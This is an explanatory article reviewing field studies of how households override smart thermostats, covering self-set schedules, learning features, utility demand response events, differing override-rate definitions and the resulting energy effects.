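# Do People Really Override Their Smart Homes? What Field Studies Show About Human Control of Automation

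## What does it mean to override a smart home?

Home automation is equipment that runs part of a house, such as the heating, lights or locks, without a person operating it each time. A smart home connects that equipment to the internet so that residents can control it from a phone and companies can control it remotely. Almost all such products give residents some way to intervene. An override is an action that replaces what the automation is currently doing, such as turning a thermostat dial. Override authority is the recognized power to do this, even if no one ever uses it.

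Much of the field evidence on how people override their smart homes comes from thermostats. Meier, Ueno and colleagues noted in *What can connected thermostats tell us about American heating and cooling habits?* (2019) that heating and cooling account for about half of home energy use in North America and Europe. Utilities and governments therefore have good reason to automate them. Connected thermostats also record in detail what people did.

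### What the thermostat does, and on whose instructions

A thermostat switches heating or cooling on and off to keep a house near a chosen temperature, the setpoint. On a manual thermostat, the setpoint stays where someone last left it. A programmable thermostat follows a fixed timetable that someone has entered, perhaps 68°F at breakfast and 62°F once everyone has gone to work. Many owners never enter one. *Few homeowners use programmable thermostats for cooling, survey finds*, an article in The Day, reports that in a 2015–16 federal survey, 41% of US homes had a programmable thermostat, but only 12% of households programmed one for cooling. ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for efficient products, dropped its endorsement of programmable thermostats in 2009, mainly because of a lack of documented savings.

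Smart thermostats add a Wi-Fi connection and a phone app. Some are also learning thermostats, which build their own schedule from sensor data and the changes people make. The best-known, the Nest, appeared in 2011. On older Nest models, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, the software at first adjusts the schedule after every manual change, and later only after changes that recur on more than one day. Turning the dial therefore changes the temperature now and also gives the software data for next week's schedule, whether or not the person meant it to. The fourth-generation model has a setting that Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* calls "Suggestions", in which the software proposes a change and the resident accepts or rejects it.

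Occupancy sensing is meant to detect whether anyone is home, so that the system doesn't heat or cool an empty house. ENERGY STAR describes two methods: checking whether the residents' phones are nearby and detecting people directly. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports that the original Nest switched to an energy-saving temperature after about two hours without movement near the device. It could therefore treat the house as empty while someone was reading in a back bedroom.

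A utility can also adjust the thermostat. During a demand response event, a period of a few hours when electricity is scarce, households use less power, either because the utility asks them to or because it makes their devices do so. The second arrangement, in which the utility or its contractor adjusts the devices itself, is direct load control. Households usually join in exchange for a rebate or a yearly payment. Google's *How Nest thermostats work with Rush Hour Rewards* sets out one such event from start to finish:

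1. The energy company forecasts a surge in demand, typically from a heat wave or a cold snap, and schedules an event for every thermostat in the program.
2. Residents get a message on the thermostat and in the app, the night before a morning event or at least an hour before an afternoon one. They can turn these messages off.
3. The thermostat may cool the house in advance, so that it needs less cooling later.
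4. During the event the air conditioner runs only in short periods, and the house warms.
5. The regular schedule resumes.

According to Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features*, the adjustment is typically up to 4°F and lasts three or four hours. Under Google's program agreement, the utility notifies Google, whose servers instruct the thermostat "without any manual intervention by you". *U.S. Smart Thermostat Adopters through the Lens of Diffusion of Innovation Theory* (Jung, 2025) cites a Phoenix utility whose program cut peak demand by more than 200 megawatts over nine events in the summer of 2023.

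### Ways of stepping in

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes an intervention, which changes a system's behavior temporarily, from a reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently, and an emergency stop, which shuts it down. Household thermostats offer versions of all three, though the effort required varies widely.

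The easiest way to override a smart thermostat is to change the setpoint. This takes seconds, but how long the change lasts depends on a setting that many people will have forgotten choosing. Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?* distinguishes a temporary hold, which ends at the next scheduled change, from a permanent hold, which lasts indefinitely. An ecobee owner can choose two hours, four hours, the next scheduled activity, "until I change it", or a prompt each time, according to *How to Set Hold Action Duration on ecobee Thermostat*. With an indefinite hold, a single change suspends the whole schedule until somebody remembers to cancel it. Michael Blair, who studies thermostat data at Wilfrid Laurier University, told Gill and Arcilla (2026) in *How ecobee's Voluntary Donate Your Data Program is Playing a Role* that a person usually comes in hot, lowers the setpoint by hand, and forgets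 to put it back.

A resident who opts out declines one automated event but stays in the program. Often they do this by changing the temperature, as in an ordinary override. When a Nest owner does so, the event ends for that house, and the thermostat takes part in the next one. On one of the Sensi thermostats in Copeland's *How can I opt out of an Active Savings Event?*, opting out takes three presses of an arrow. Nest's *How do I enroll in Rush Hour Rewards or Seasonal Savings* warns that people who opt out repeatedly may lose some of their incentives. Southern California Edison reserves the right to remove a customer who opts out within the first hour of every event in a season, according to Renew Home's *Southern California Edison*. Copeland also lists "mandatory events", which residents cannot opt out of.

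Editing the rule takes more effort and lasts longer. Google's *Temperature schedules for the Nest thermostat* lists ten steps for adding one entry to a schedule, a few of them optional, including finding the thermostat in the app, opening the schedule, picking a day, picking or creating a named temperature, setting the time, choosing other days, choosing a sensor, and saving. The new entry then applies every week until someone edits it. Editing an existing named temperature changes it everywhere it appears in the schedule.

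Disabling turns an automated feature off until someone turns it on again. It takes a few taps, provided the person knows which feature is responsible. Someone who switches off a Nest thermostat's learning keeps the schedule the software has already built, and the thermostat still changes the temperature when the house seems empty. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* explains that this is a separate setting. A feature can also stay off after the reason for disabling it has passed. Herrmann gives the example of truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking assistant at highway entrances, where it brakes needlessly, and sometimes fail to switch it on again. He would prefer a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and then restores it.

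The last form of override is abandonment, in which a household stops using a feature or device altogether. Replacing a thermostat means buying and wiring in another, and the household gives up the useful automation along with the annoying kind.

Lasting changes to a smart home generally take more effort than temporary ones. A person whose house is too cold at six every morning can press a button every day for years without taking the five minutes needed to fix the schedule. Herrmann treats a run of identical interventions as a sign that the system needs reconfiguring. He also ranks interventions by mental effort, from briefly suspending a burglar alarm to postponing several appliances until the sun is back on the solar panels. The latter requires a person to foresee how one change affects the others. He derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test it on users.

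### When an override amounts to control

A button on the wall does not by itself show that a resident can override a smart home. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. They argue that effective oversight requires a person to have the power to make a relevant difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into stages. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then be able to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

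Both groups considered people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system, as European law now requires, such as a radiologist who checks automated scan readings. Nobody has that job at home, but the groups' requirements carry over to the household as five conditions. The person must notice what the automation is doing, understand it well enough to judge it, be able to act in time, act if the judgment calls for it, and get the intended effect.

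Suppose a utility event raises a family's thermostat setpoint from 74°F to 78°F at four on a hot afternoon, while a baby sleeps upstairs. Control can fail at any of the five points.

- **Noticing.** The father turned off event messages last summer. He is in the cool basement and has no idea that anything has changed.
- **Understanding.** He feels the heat, concludes that the air conditioner has broken, and calls a repair company.
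- **Acting in time.** He understands perfectly well, but he is in a meeting until six and only his phone has the app. Or the event is one of the mandatory kind.
- **Acting.** He is at home and means to cancel the event, then starts cooking and forgets.
- **Effect.** He cancels it at half past five by setting the thermostat to 66°F, thinking that a lower number cools a house faster. It does not, and the bedroom stays hot well into the evening. If the thermostat is a Nest, the words "Rush Hour" remain on the display until the event was due to end, even though the opt-out succeeded, so he may doubt that it worked.

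The fourth condition needs care. If the father had checked on the baby, decided that 78°F would do no harm and left the thermostat alone, he would still have been in control. To an outside observer, that afternoon would have looked the same as the one when he forgot.

### Overriding oneself, a guess, or somebody else

Turning up the thermostat can mean overriding yourself, the software or the utility, depending on how the temperature was set. Suppose a woman gets up at six to a cold house and turns up the heat. If she entered the schedule herself, she is overriding her own earlier instruction, either because she has changed her mind or because today differs from the day she planned for. If the software inferred from past mornings that she rises at seven, she is correcting a wrong guess about her wishes, and the correction may alter later guesses. If her utility lowered the heating for a winter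 event, she is refusing an outside party that has its own reasons for wanting her house cooler, and under their agreement the refusal may cost her money.

The meaning of a high override rate depends on what people are overriding. If they often override a schedule they set themselves, that suggests their routine is irregular or the schedule is badly made. If they often correct a schedule the system learned, that suggests poor inference by the system. If they often refuse a utility's adjustments, that may mean only that the payment is too small to make up for the discomfort.

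Real products blur these distinctions. The older learning Nests choose only temperatures that a person has set at least once, so even their guesses draw on the resident's own choices. A utility event requires the resident's earlier consent to the program, so opting out also suspends her own decision. Some energy providers install what Copeland calls "optimized schedules", which look like an ordinary timetable in the app. The resident can't edit them or turn them off, but she can temporarily hold a different temperature. Factory defaults are the settings that apply if a person does nothing. Meier and colleagues report that someone who rushed through setting up an ecobee in the late 2010s got 69°F for winter hours at home, a temperature that the resident never chose and no software inferred from her habits.

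### What the evidence can reveal

Device logs record behavior as it happens, across thousands of homes and for years, without relying on anyone's memory. They show how often people change a setpoint, at what hour and for how long, but not why. One of Yang and Newman's participants turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter's visit, and his Nest treated the change as a new habit. A log would contain the lower setpoint, but the reason came out only in an interview. Logs also make it easy to quote an override rate, the share of automated events or actions that people override, without stating the unit. If every household in a program opts out of one event in ten, the rate is 10% when calculated by event and 100% when calculated by household.

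In randomized experiments, researchers assign households by chance to different treatments, such as different default settings or messages before an event. A large enough difference between the groups is then good evidence that the treatment caused it. Researchers can seldom infer this from logs alone, because people who frequently override their systems may differ from their neighbors in many other ways. However, experiments answer narrower questions, usually about one program over one or two seasons.

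Unlike the other methods, diaries and interviews show what people noticed, how they thought the device worked, and what they meant to do but never did. Their samples are small and often unusual. Yang and Newman spoke to 23 people, and 18 of the 19 who were mainly in charge of their household's thermostat were men.

Much of the log evidence comes from one program, Donate Your Data, run by the Canadian thermostat maker ecobee. Owners opt in through the app, and ecobee removes their names before sharing the records with researchers. Every five minutes the thermostat logs its setpoints, the indoor temperature and humidity, any motion, and how long the heating or cooling ran. Owners supply the home's location, size and age and the number of occupants. Meier and colleagues date the program to 2015, and ecobee announced it publicly in October 2016 (ecobee, 2016). By mid-2018 it covered about 50,000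 thermostats, and Gill and Arcilla report that more than 200,000 owners had joined by March 2026.

All of these households chose to buy this brand of thermostat and then agreed to share its data. Smart thermostats were uncommon for most of the period. By Jung's count, 3.6% of US homes had one in the 2015 federal energy survey and 10.8% in the 2020 survey. Meier and colleagues compared 8,575 of the donating homes with the nationally representative 2015 survey and found the houses surprisingly ordinary. They were only 4% larger on average and had a similar spread of ages, and household sizes were also similar except for people living alone. The researchers thought the occupants were probably richer and more comfortable with technology than the average American, but could not check because the program doesn't collect income data or record whether a home includes small children or elderly people.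 The mix of households also changed over time. Jung compared earlier and later adopters among more than 44,500 of these households and found that the share living in homes built before 1950 rose from 26% to 42%, while the share living alone rose from 11% to 16%.

For a study of overriding, this selection matters more than the size of the houses. People who explore an app's menus closely enough to donate their data probably know how to change a schedule and cancel a hold. They may override more than other people because they know how, or less because they have set the schedule up properly, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. The logs also contain almost no information about abandonment. Meier and colleagues consider a power failure the likely explanation when a thermostat stops reporting, but a thermostat also stops reporting when somebody takes it off the wall.

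## How often do people override their own thermostat schedules, and to what effect?

In a California field experiment, households with a free smart thermostat overrode their own schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, recruited 1,385 households in public places such as malls, markets and festivals between July 2012 and February 2013. They offered a randomly chosen half a smart thermostat with free professional installation, while the control group kept their existing thermostats. All participants owned their homes and had central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. Electricity and gas meter readings covered the 18 months to December 2013.

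The thermostat was a Honeywell touchscreen model with an app and website from the energy software company Opower. Residents entered the temperatures for each day of the week themselves, whereas a Nest generates its own schedule. Anyone who changed the setpoint by hand was therefore overriding the household's own instructions.

Several features nudged people toward saving energy. When someone chose a scheduled setpoint, the app compared it with the choices of similar households and rated its efficiency. After an override, the thermostat offered to make the change permanent only if it used less energy than the schedule.

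### Counting the overrides

Brandon and colleagues had a log of almost four million events from 372 of the homes, covering July 2012 to January 2013. Nearly every household entered a schedule, typically on the day of installation. The schedules were frugal, with heating setpoints averaging about 64°F (the US Department of Energy recommends 68°F) and cooling setpoints averaging about 79°F (the department recommends 78°F).

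On an average day, 3.7 scheduled temperature settings took effect in each household, such as a higher one before breakfast and a lower one at bedtime, and residents made 1.7 overrides. Brandon and colleagues adjusted the override figure to count only days when the system heated or cooled the house.

The log did not label changes as scheduled or manual, so the researchers inferred this from the time of each change. A schedule acts at the start of a minute, whereas a person may press a button at any second. Plotted by second, the changes were spread evenly except for a large spike in the first few seconds of the minute. The researchers therefore counted every change in the first three seconds as scheduled and every other change as an override. The changes they classed as scheduled fell mostly on the hour or half hour, when people tend to set scheduled changes. About one manual change in 20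 will still land in those three seconds by chance and be counted as scheduled, and a scheduled change that registers slightly late will be counted as an override.

People generally overrode their schedules to make the house warmer when heating and colder when cooling. On average, they overrode the heating to 67.5°F and the cooling to 77.5°F. Heating overrides peaked in the morning and early evening, while cooling overrides increased through the day until about 6 p.m.

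No household in the log had owned the thermostat for more than about seven months, and people may fiddle more with a new device than with one they have had for years. Most of the log also comes from fall and winter, so it contains much less about summer cooling.

### What happened to energy use

Engineers' estimates for California implied that the thermostats would cut these households' total electricity use by 1.3% and their gas use by 4.0%. In 2019 ecobee advertised on its website savings of up to 23% on heating and cooling, compared with a house kept at one constant temperature. Brandon and colleagues estimated that the thermostats lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.7%, but neither result was distinguishable from zero.

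To estimate these effects, the researchers compared all households offered a thermostat with all those that were not. Households that accept a free thermostat may differ from those that decline it, so comparing only the accepters with the control group would have undone the benefit of random assignment. The researchers then scaled up the difference to account for the 27% of households that were offered a thermostat but never got one, because 19% declined it and technical problems prevented installation in another 8%. If the offer had cut average gas use by 1%, the estimated effect in homes with the thermostat would have been about 1.4%.

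The gas result is firmer than the electricity result. Its margin of error runs from a saving of about 2% to an increase of about 6%, which excludes the 4% saving that engineers predicted. For electricity the margin is almost 4% either way, so the predicted saving of 1.3% remains possible. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed model rules out the electricity prediction too, but the standard error they report is too large to support that claim.

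The thermostats did appear to help on 18 days when the local utility asked customers to conserve. Households with one used 4% less electricity on those days, though their use rose again before the peak period ended. The researchers found no such effect during alerts from the state's grid operator, and they tested so many subgroups that one or two positive results could be due to chance.

The thermostat was also an early model. It did not use the location of residents' phones to detect an empty house, as some later models do, and it predates features such as the automated response to electricity prices that Blonz et al. (2025) tested with ecobee. Brandon and colleagues reply that their thermostat had the core features of current ones, scheduling and remote control. That is a fair point about schedule overrides, but the energy result may not carry over to thermostats that automate more.

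### Did the overrides cancel the savings?

Brandon and colleagues attribute the missing savings to how people used the thermostats. They grouped the Northern California households by how many scheduled setpoints each ran and compared each group's gas use with the control group's. Households above the median used 8% less gas, and the top tenth used 19% less, roughly what manufacturers promise. Households that scheduled less showed no measurable saving.

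This comparison cannot show that scheduling caused the savings, and Brandon and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Households were offered thermostats at random, but they decided for themselves how to use them. A couple who both take office jobs that winter will probably program more setbacks and burn less gas, but they would have burned less with their old thermostat too. The researchers made the comparison to reproduce the assumption in engineering models that everyone uses the device as intended.

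Manufacturers' figures can have the same problem. Resideo's *Honeywell Home Thermostat Users Who Use Scheduling Feature Consistently Can Save* reports savings of 22% on heating and 17% on cooling, but only for people who consistently use the recommended schedule.

Sorting the same households by how often they overrode their schedules gives the theory less support. The half that overrode least used 2.5% less gas than the control group, and the half that overrode most used 3.7% less, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Only the most frequent tenth of overriders stood out, using about 32% more gas than the control group. If overrides had cancelled out the savings in most homes, the households that seldom overrode should still have saved gas.

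Another possible explanation is that the control households were already turning the heat down at bedtime, which would have left a smart thermostat little to save even if its owner followed the schedule closely. The researchers could not observe how these households used their old thermostats. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the smart thermostats did not produce the predicted gas savings, but much weaker evidence that overrides were the reason.

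Later ecobee data also suggest that overrides waste less energy than people assume. Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner studied schedule overrides on 20,000 ecobee thermostats in a 2021 paper. *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024) reports that Huchuk's team found behavior that raised energy use, by 2–4%, in only a small proportion of the data. In ASHRAE Journal's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021), Huchuk said that most of the thermostats had few overrides to study, and that reducing overrides might not save energy as easily as some evaluations imply.

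Kaspar and colleagues reported about one override every two days in Quebec winters, less than a third of the California rate. They had selected 119 of 701 homes, keeping those where a colder room made people more likely to turn up the heat, so even this group is not typical. They also counted only the start of each hold, which usually lasts two to four hours. Someone who changes the temperature three times in an evening might count once in their data and three times in the California log.

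Averages also hide large differences between homes. *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data*, which used records from more than 100,000 thermostats, reports that a single model of everyone's behavior made extremely poor predictions. Personal habits also affect whether people override utility events. *A data driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response* lists how often people usually change their setpoints among the main influences.

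### Unused schedules, then unchanged ones

Before smart thermostats, the usual complaint about programmable thermostats was that people did not use the schedules at all. Peffer, Perry and colleagues wrote in 2013 that programmable thermostats could save 5–15% of energy in theory, but saved little or nothing in practice compared with manual ones. An earlier review, *How people use thermostats in homes*, noted that homes with programmable thermostats could use more energy, depending on how people used them.

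Many owners put their thermostats on permanent hold. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2003 study of 35,471 Carrier thermostats in New York and California homes, in which 53% were on hold overall and 35% in California. A count of overrides can miss this, because a hold that lasts all year may register as a single override.

Owners' accounts were a poor guide to what their thermostats were doing. In *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats*, Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015) surveyed 192 people in 2010 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. About 40% of those with a programmable thermostat said they did not use its programming. The researchers offered a bonus for a photograph of the thermostat and received 30 usable ones. A third of the photographed thermostats were on hold,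 and half of their owners had said they used programs.

Meier and colleagues found the same mismatch in 20 low-income Wisconsin homes, where 85% of respondents said they used the programming features but photographs showed only 30% of the thermostats running a program. Both samples are tiny, but in each the photographs contradicted much of what people had said.

Smart thermostats have made houses more likely to have a working schedule. An ecobee comes with three, called Home, Sleep and Away, and the California experiment provided an installer. It may now be more common for a house to have a schedule that runs every day without anyone revisiting it than to have no working schedule.

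*Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examined ecobee logs from 1,263 California homes from 2017 to 2025. It grouped the homes partly by the names of their schedules. Some owners had added their own names, including "movie time", "puppy" and "nothere". But 801 homes, or 63.4%, fell into a group that used only the factory names and varied the temperature little between them. This group's settings showed no drift from year to year and no detectable shift even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home all day.

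Méndez and colleagues conclude that these households set up the thermostat at installation and never returned to the settings. This is a plausible inference, but a group's typical setpoint can hold steady while individual homes move in opposite directions. Keeping the name "Home" also doesn't prove that a household kept the factory temperatures. Another 40 homes used only the factory names but had clearly chosen their own settings, with winter heating at about 65°F when someone was home, 60°F at night and 58°F when everyone was out. The selection of homes probably also affected the result, because the researchers excluded thermostats that had changed owners and favored those with the longest and most complete records, which likely left them with settled households whose routines seldom changed.

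Another 29.5% of the ecobee homes added custom schedules over the years, for weekends, work or times when electricity was expensive. The amount of heating and cooling depended on the temperatures people set in these schedules, and having more schedules did not by itself predict less of either.

### Why people override the schedule and leave it as it is

In 2010, Meier and colleagues interviewed six people in Berkeley and San Francisco about their thermostats. Many admitted to using the thermostat as an on-off switch. The rest frequently overrode their schedules but rarely changed them, often only once a year.

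An override solves the immediate problem, which removes most of the motive to fix the schedule. Someone who wakes up cold and turns up the heat is warm again by the time she is free to find the right menu. The California thermostat didn't encourage a lasting fix in such cases because it offered to make a change permanent only when the change saved energy.

In other homes, there may be no better schedule. Huchuk and his coauthors had hoped to find individual thermostats that people overrode repeatedly under similar conditions, which would have made the overrides predictable. He told ASHRAE Journal that he was surprised by how much the conditions varied. Someone who gets home at four one day and seven the next cannot solve the problem by editing the schedule, so a rough schedule with occasional overrides may be the most sensible arrangement.

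No study here measured both habits in a large group of homes. Brandon and colleagues counted overrides during the first months of ownership, while Méndez and colleagues tracked schedules for years but did not count overrides. Brandon's participants were homeowners who signed up in public places in 2012 and early 2013 and got a free Honeywell thermostat. Méndez's were ecobee owners who had agreed to share their data.

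Researchers disagree about how typical the ecobee owners are. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* describes them as skewed toward newer, larger homes and higher incomes, while *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) treats them as close to average, based on the 2019 comparison with the federal survey. It would be a mistake to combine the two California results into a picture of a typical household that overrides 1.7 times a day and never edits its schedule.

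### Comfort now or savings later

When people override their own thermostat schedule, they have noticed a problem and corrected it within minutes. By that standard, home thermostats give people excellent control. But the override may also defeat a goal the household chose earlier, and it is hard to say which decision should count for more.

One reading treats the override as a lapse. Suppose a family looks at its gas bills in October and schedules the heating for 64°F. On a January evening, someone feels chilly and uses a phone to raise it to 68°F. This adds little to the bill that night, so nobody thinks about it, and it happens again the next night. By the end of the winter, the family has spent money it meant to save, without ever deciding to abandon the plan. Brandon and colleagues take roughly this view, and they point out that the app makes such lapses easier because people no longer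 have to walk to the thermostat. On this reading, the family has good control over the temperature at any given moment but poor control over its heating for the winter as a whole.

The other reading is that the schedule was a guess and the override is the better-informed decision. In October, while an app rated the efficiency of each choice, the family had to predict how 64°F would feel in January, and by January they knew. The average heating override in the experiment was to 67.5°F, still slightly below the government's recommended 68°F, and the average cooling override was half a degree below the recommended 78°F. Many of these people were correcting a schedule that had been too austere, and few households care only about energy.

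Some overrides that look wasteful in the log were probably part of a plan to save energy. A small number of households scheduled about 55°F from the morning, which effectively switched the heating off, and then turned it up by hand when they came home at varying times. Brandon and colleagues found that these homes accounted for most of the overrides of more than 10°F. Each one appears as a large increase in energy use, even though the household had avoided heating empty rooms all day. If they had scheduled the heat to come on at four every afternoon, they would have overridden it less but might have burned more gas.

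Leaving the automation alone doesn't guarantee savings either. *The Impact of Climate Change*, an analysis of smart thermostat data, compared households within the same city. Those that automated the choice between heating and cooling responded less to changes in outdoor temperature, and their heating energy use stayed elevated.

The second reading seems the better default for an occasional override, since the person in the room usually knows something that the schedule doesn't account for. The first becomes more convincing when the same override recurs every night and the household still says it wants the savings. Logs alone can't show which reading is right, partly because they don't record who made the change. If one partner scheduled 64°F and the other keeps choosing 68°F, neither has abandoned their own plan.

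Asking people would help. If the California thermostat had offered to make the warmer overrides permanent too, a resident who accepted would have been saying that the schedule was wrong. A resident who declined might have still wanted 64°F as the usual setting and 68°F only for that night, or might have been too busy to read the question.

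## How often do people override a utility that adjusts their thermostat?

In the summer of 2019, people with ecobee thermostats overrode 12.9% of the events in which a utility raised their cooling setpoint. This figure comes from *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021), which covered 6,389 thermostats in North America. Other studies of ecobee data found rates as high as 38.5%, partly because the researchers counted different things.

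### One summer event, hour by hour

*Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events* (Tomat, Vellei and colleagues, 2022) compares what happened in two homes that were part of a demand response event on August 20, 2019. The event included hundreds of thermostats, most of them probably in Canada.

Residents get notice of such events the day before. About 30% of the events that Tomat and colleagues studied began with precooling, typically for half an hour. At 3 p.m. on August 20, the setpoint rose to 77°F. The most common increase across all the events was 4°F. An air conditioner stops when the setpoint rises above the house's temperature.

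The first hour of an event usually saves the most power. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty give two reasons in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (2026), drawing on a Sacramento program with more than 30,000 participants. The house warms to the higher setpoint and the air conditioner starts again, and some people get too hot and put the temperature back. Tomat and colleagues found that the indoor temperature rose by only about 1.3°F in the first three hours in homes where the whole event ran and the thermostat then returned to its schedule.

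One of the two homes stayed at 77°F until the event ended at 6 p.m. In the other, someone lowered the setpoint to about 75°F at 5 p.m., so the utility lost the last hour of the event. The residents kept lowering the setpoint through the evening, until it was below the temperature they had accepted earlier that day.

Power use tends to jump when an event ends, even if nobody overrides it, because many air conditioners start cooling warm houses at once. This rebound can create a new peak. Residents who keep lowering their setpoints, as in the second home, make the rebound larger.

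### One event in eight, or more than one in three?

Sarran and colleagues counted an override when someone interrupted an event before its scheduled end. The average event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours.

Tomat and colleagues analyzed 1,509 events on 990 thermostats, counting each time a thermostat took part as a separate event. People ended about 13% of them early. This matches the earlier result but is only weak independent confirmation, because both teams used ecobee's Donate Your Data records and 976 of the 1,509 events took place on that one August afternoon, in the same summer that Sarran's team studied.

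The 38.5% figure also counts events, about one in four, in which someone had manually set a temperature before the event began. The event still ran in full in those homes, but afterward the thermostat returned to the manual setting instead of the schedule. Tomat and colleagues suggest that people were preparing for the event, having received notice the day before. Some probably were, but people also change the temperature on ordinary afternoons. The Californians, for example, overrode their own schedules 1.7 times a day. The researchers did not check how often these households had a manual setting in place on days without an event, so the 13% is the better measure of how often people refused.

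A third paper, *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023), also used ecobee's donated data but reports that users overrode 35% of direct load control, almost three times the rate Sarran and colleagues found. Both papers describe an override in much the same way, as a user interrupting the utility's control by adjusting the setpoint, so the definition alone doesn't explain the difference. The two samples may differ in their years, seasons or utilities. The 2023 paper also sorted users into "compliant" ones, who rarely override, and "non-compliant" ones, who often do, so an average rate may describe few households.

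These rates cover only people who agreed to let a utility adjust their thermostat, and most ecobee owners have not. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) reports that 13.6% of 112,983 households had joined eco+, the package of energy-saving features that lets ecobee owners enroll in utility programs. Members also choose how large a change to allow, and nearly half chose a level that permits a 2°F setback during an event.

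Bourg, Godinez and colleagues note in *Beyond Automation* (2026) that California utilities infer low opt-out rates from surveys of participants, but also routinely remove customers who opt out often. A low rate late in such a program may be partly due to these removals.

### How 12% can also be 4%

Suppose a utility controls the thermostat, water heater and car charger in each of 100 homes. During one event, 12 households each opt one device out. The opt-out rate is 12% if the utility counts households (12 out of 100) but 4% if it counts devices (12 out of 300).

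The override rate also depends on how time is counted. If those 12 homes opt out only for the last hour of a three-hour event, the utility loses 12 of its 900 device-hours, or 1.3%. Over a summer with eight such events, the share of households that ever opt out could range from 12%, if the same homes do it each time, to 96%, if different homes do.

Each of these figures measures something different. A utility planning its power supply needs to know how many device-hours it will lose to overrides. The share of households that override at least once in a season would show how many people ever do so, but none of the rates below measure that.

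| Study | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarran and colleagues | Events that someone interrupted, summer 2019 | 12.9% |
| Tomat and colleagues | Events on individual thermostats that someone ended early | 13% |
| Tomat and colleagues | The same, plus events that began with a manual setting in place | 38.5% |
| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | "DLC" (direct load control) that users overrode | 35% |
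| *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (2022) | Participants who left an event, averaged over events, Southern California, 2019 | About 15% |
| National Grid pilot in Massachusetts, cited by Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* | Participants who overrode or opted out of one event | 10% (three hours); up to 30% (eight hours) |

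Ranking these programs from most to least acceptable would be a mistake. The first two rows are the easiest to compare, and they share much of their data. The National Grid row shows that override rates can vary widely even within one program, depending on how long its events last.

### Is discomfort the trigger?

Kane and Sharma measured how long people wait before changing a setpoint. They used ecobee logs from 27,764 thermostats up to September 2018 and focused on about 1,400 homes whose owners reported living alone. For each manual change, they calculated the time since the previous setpoint change, whether a person or the thermostat had made it. They kept only cases where motion sensors suggested someone had been home throughout, for up to two hours. Half of the 2°F corrections came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8°F corrections within about 15. Kane and Sharma conclude that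 greater discomfort makes people act sooner.

The 2°F and 8°F figures are the sizes of people's own corrections, not of the changes that came before them, and the times cover only people who made a correction. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of households would override a utility within 15 minutes if it raised their setpoints by 8°F. More than half of the manual changes followed an earlier setting by the same user, and the data contained too few utility events to analyze separately.

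Discomfort probably causes many overrides. In the Ontario experiment with automated responses to electricity prices, Blonz and colleagues found that the gap between the indoor temperature and the household's preferred temperature grew quickly just before an override. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a 2025 Northeastern University dissertation, proposes that discomfort builds up over time until the person acts. Someone might tolerate a room that is 3°F too warm for an hour but not for two. The dissertation compared this theory with two simpler ones, in which people act once the temperature passes a threshold or after a fixed delay. Across 634 thermostats, the theory of accumulating discomfort predicted overrides better on one measure of accuracy and about equally well on another.

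But discomfort can't explain all the fast corrections. A house doesn't normally warm by 8°F in the 15 minutes after its air conditioner stops. In Ontario, homes took about three hours to become uncomfortably warm. Kane and Sharma found that 24% of the manual changes in single-person homes came within ten minutes of the previous setpoint change, and suggest that these people had noticed or predicted the change. Someone who hears the air conditioner stop, or sees 78°F on the display, can override the thermostat before the room feels any different.

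Thermostat logs show when people change the temperature, but not why. For *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2024), Pathak, Kang and colleagues sent short questions to the phones of adults in 20 households in Massachusetts and Colorado in the fall of 2023. Some questions arrived just after a thermostat change and others at random times. Of the 220 answers that gave a reason for acting, 118 mentioned being too hot or too cold. Almost half gave at least one reason other than being too hot or too cold. Thirty-six mentioned conditions outdoors, 19 mentioned another person, and only one mentioned money.

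These answers also covered opening windows, changing clothes and switching on fans, so 118 out of 220 is not the share of thermostat overrides caused by discomfort. The questions were not about utility events, which the researchers planned to simulate in a second phase.

### Who overrides, and when

Sarran and colleagues looked for predictors of overrides with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by whichever factor best separates overridden events from the rest. The most important factors were how often people normally changed their setpoints, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and the household's previous experience of events.

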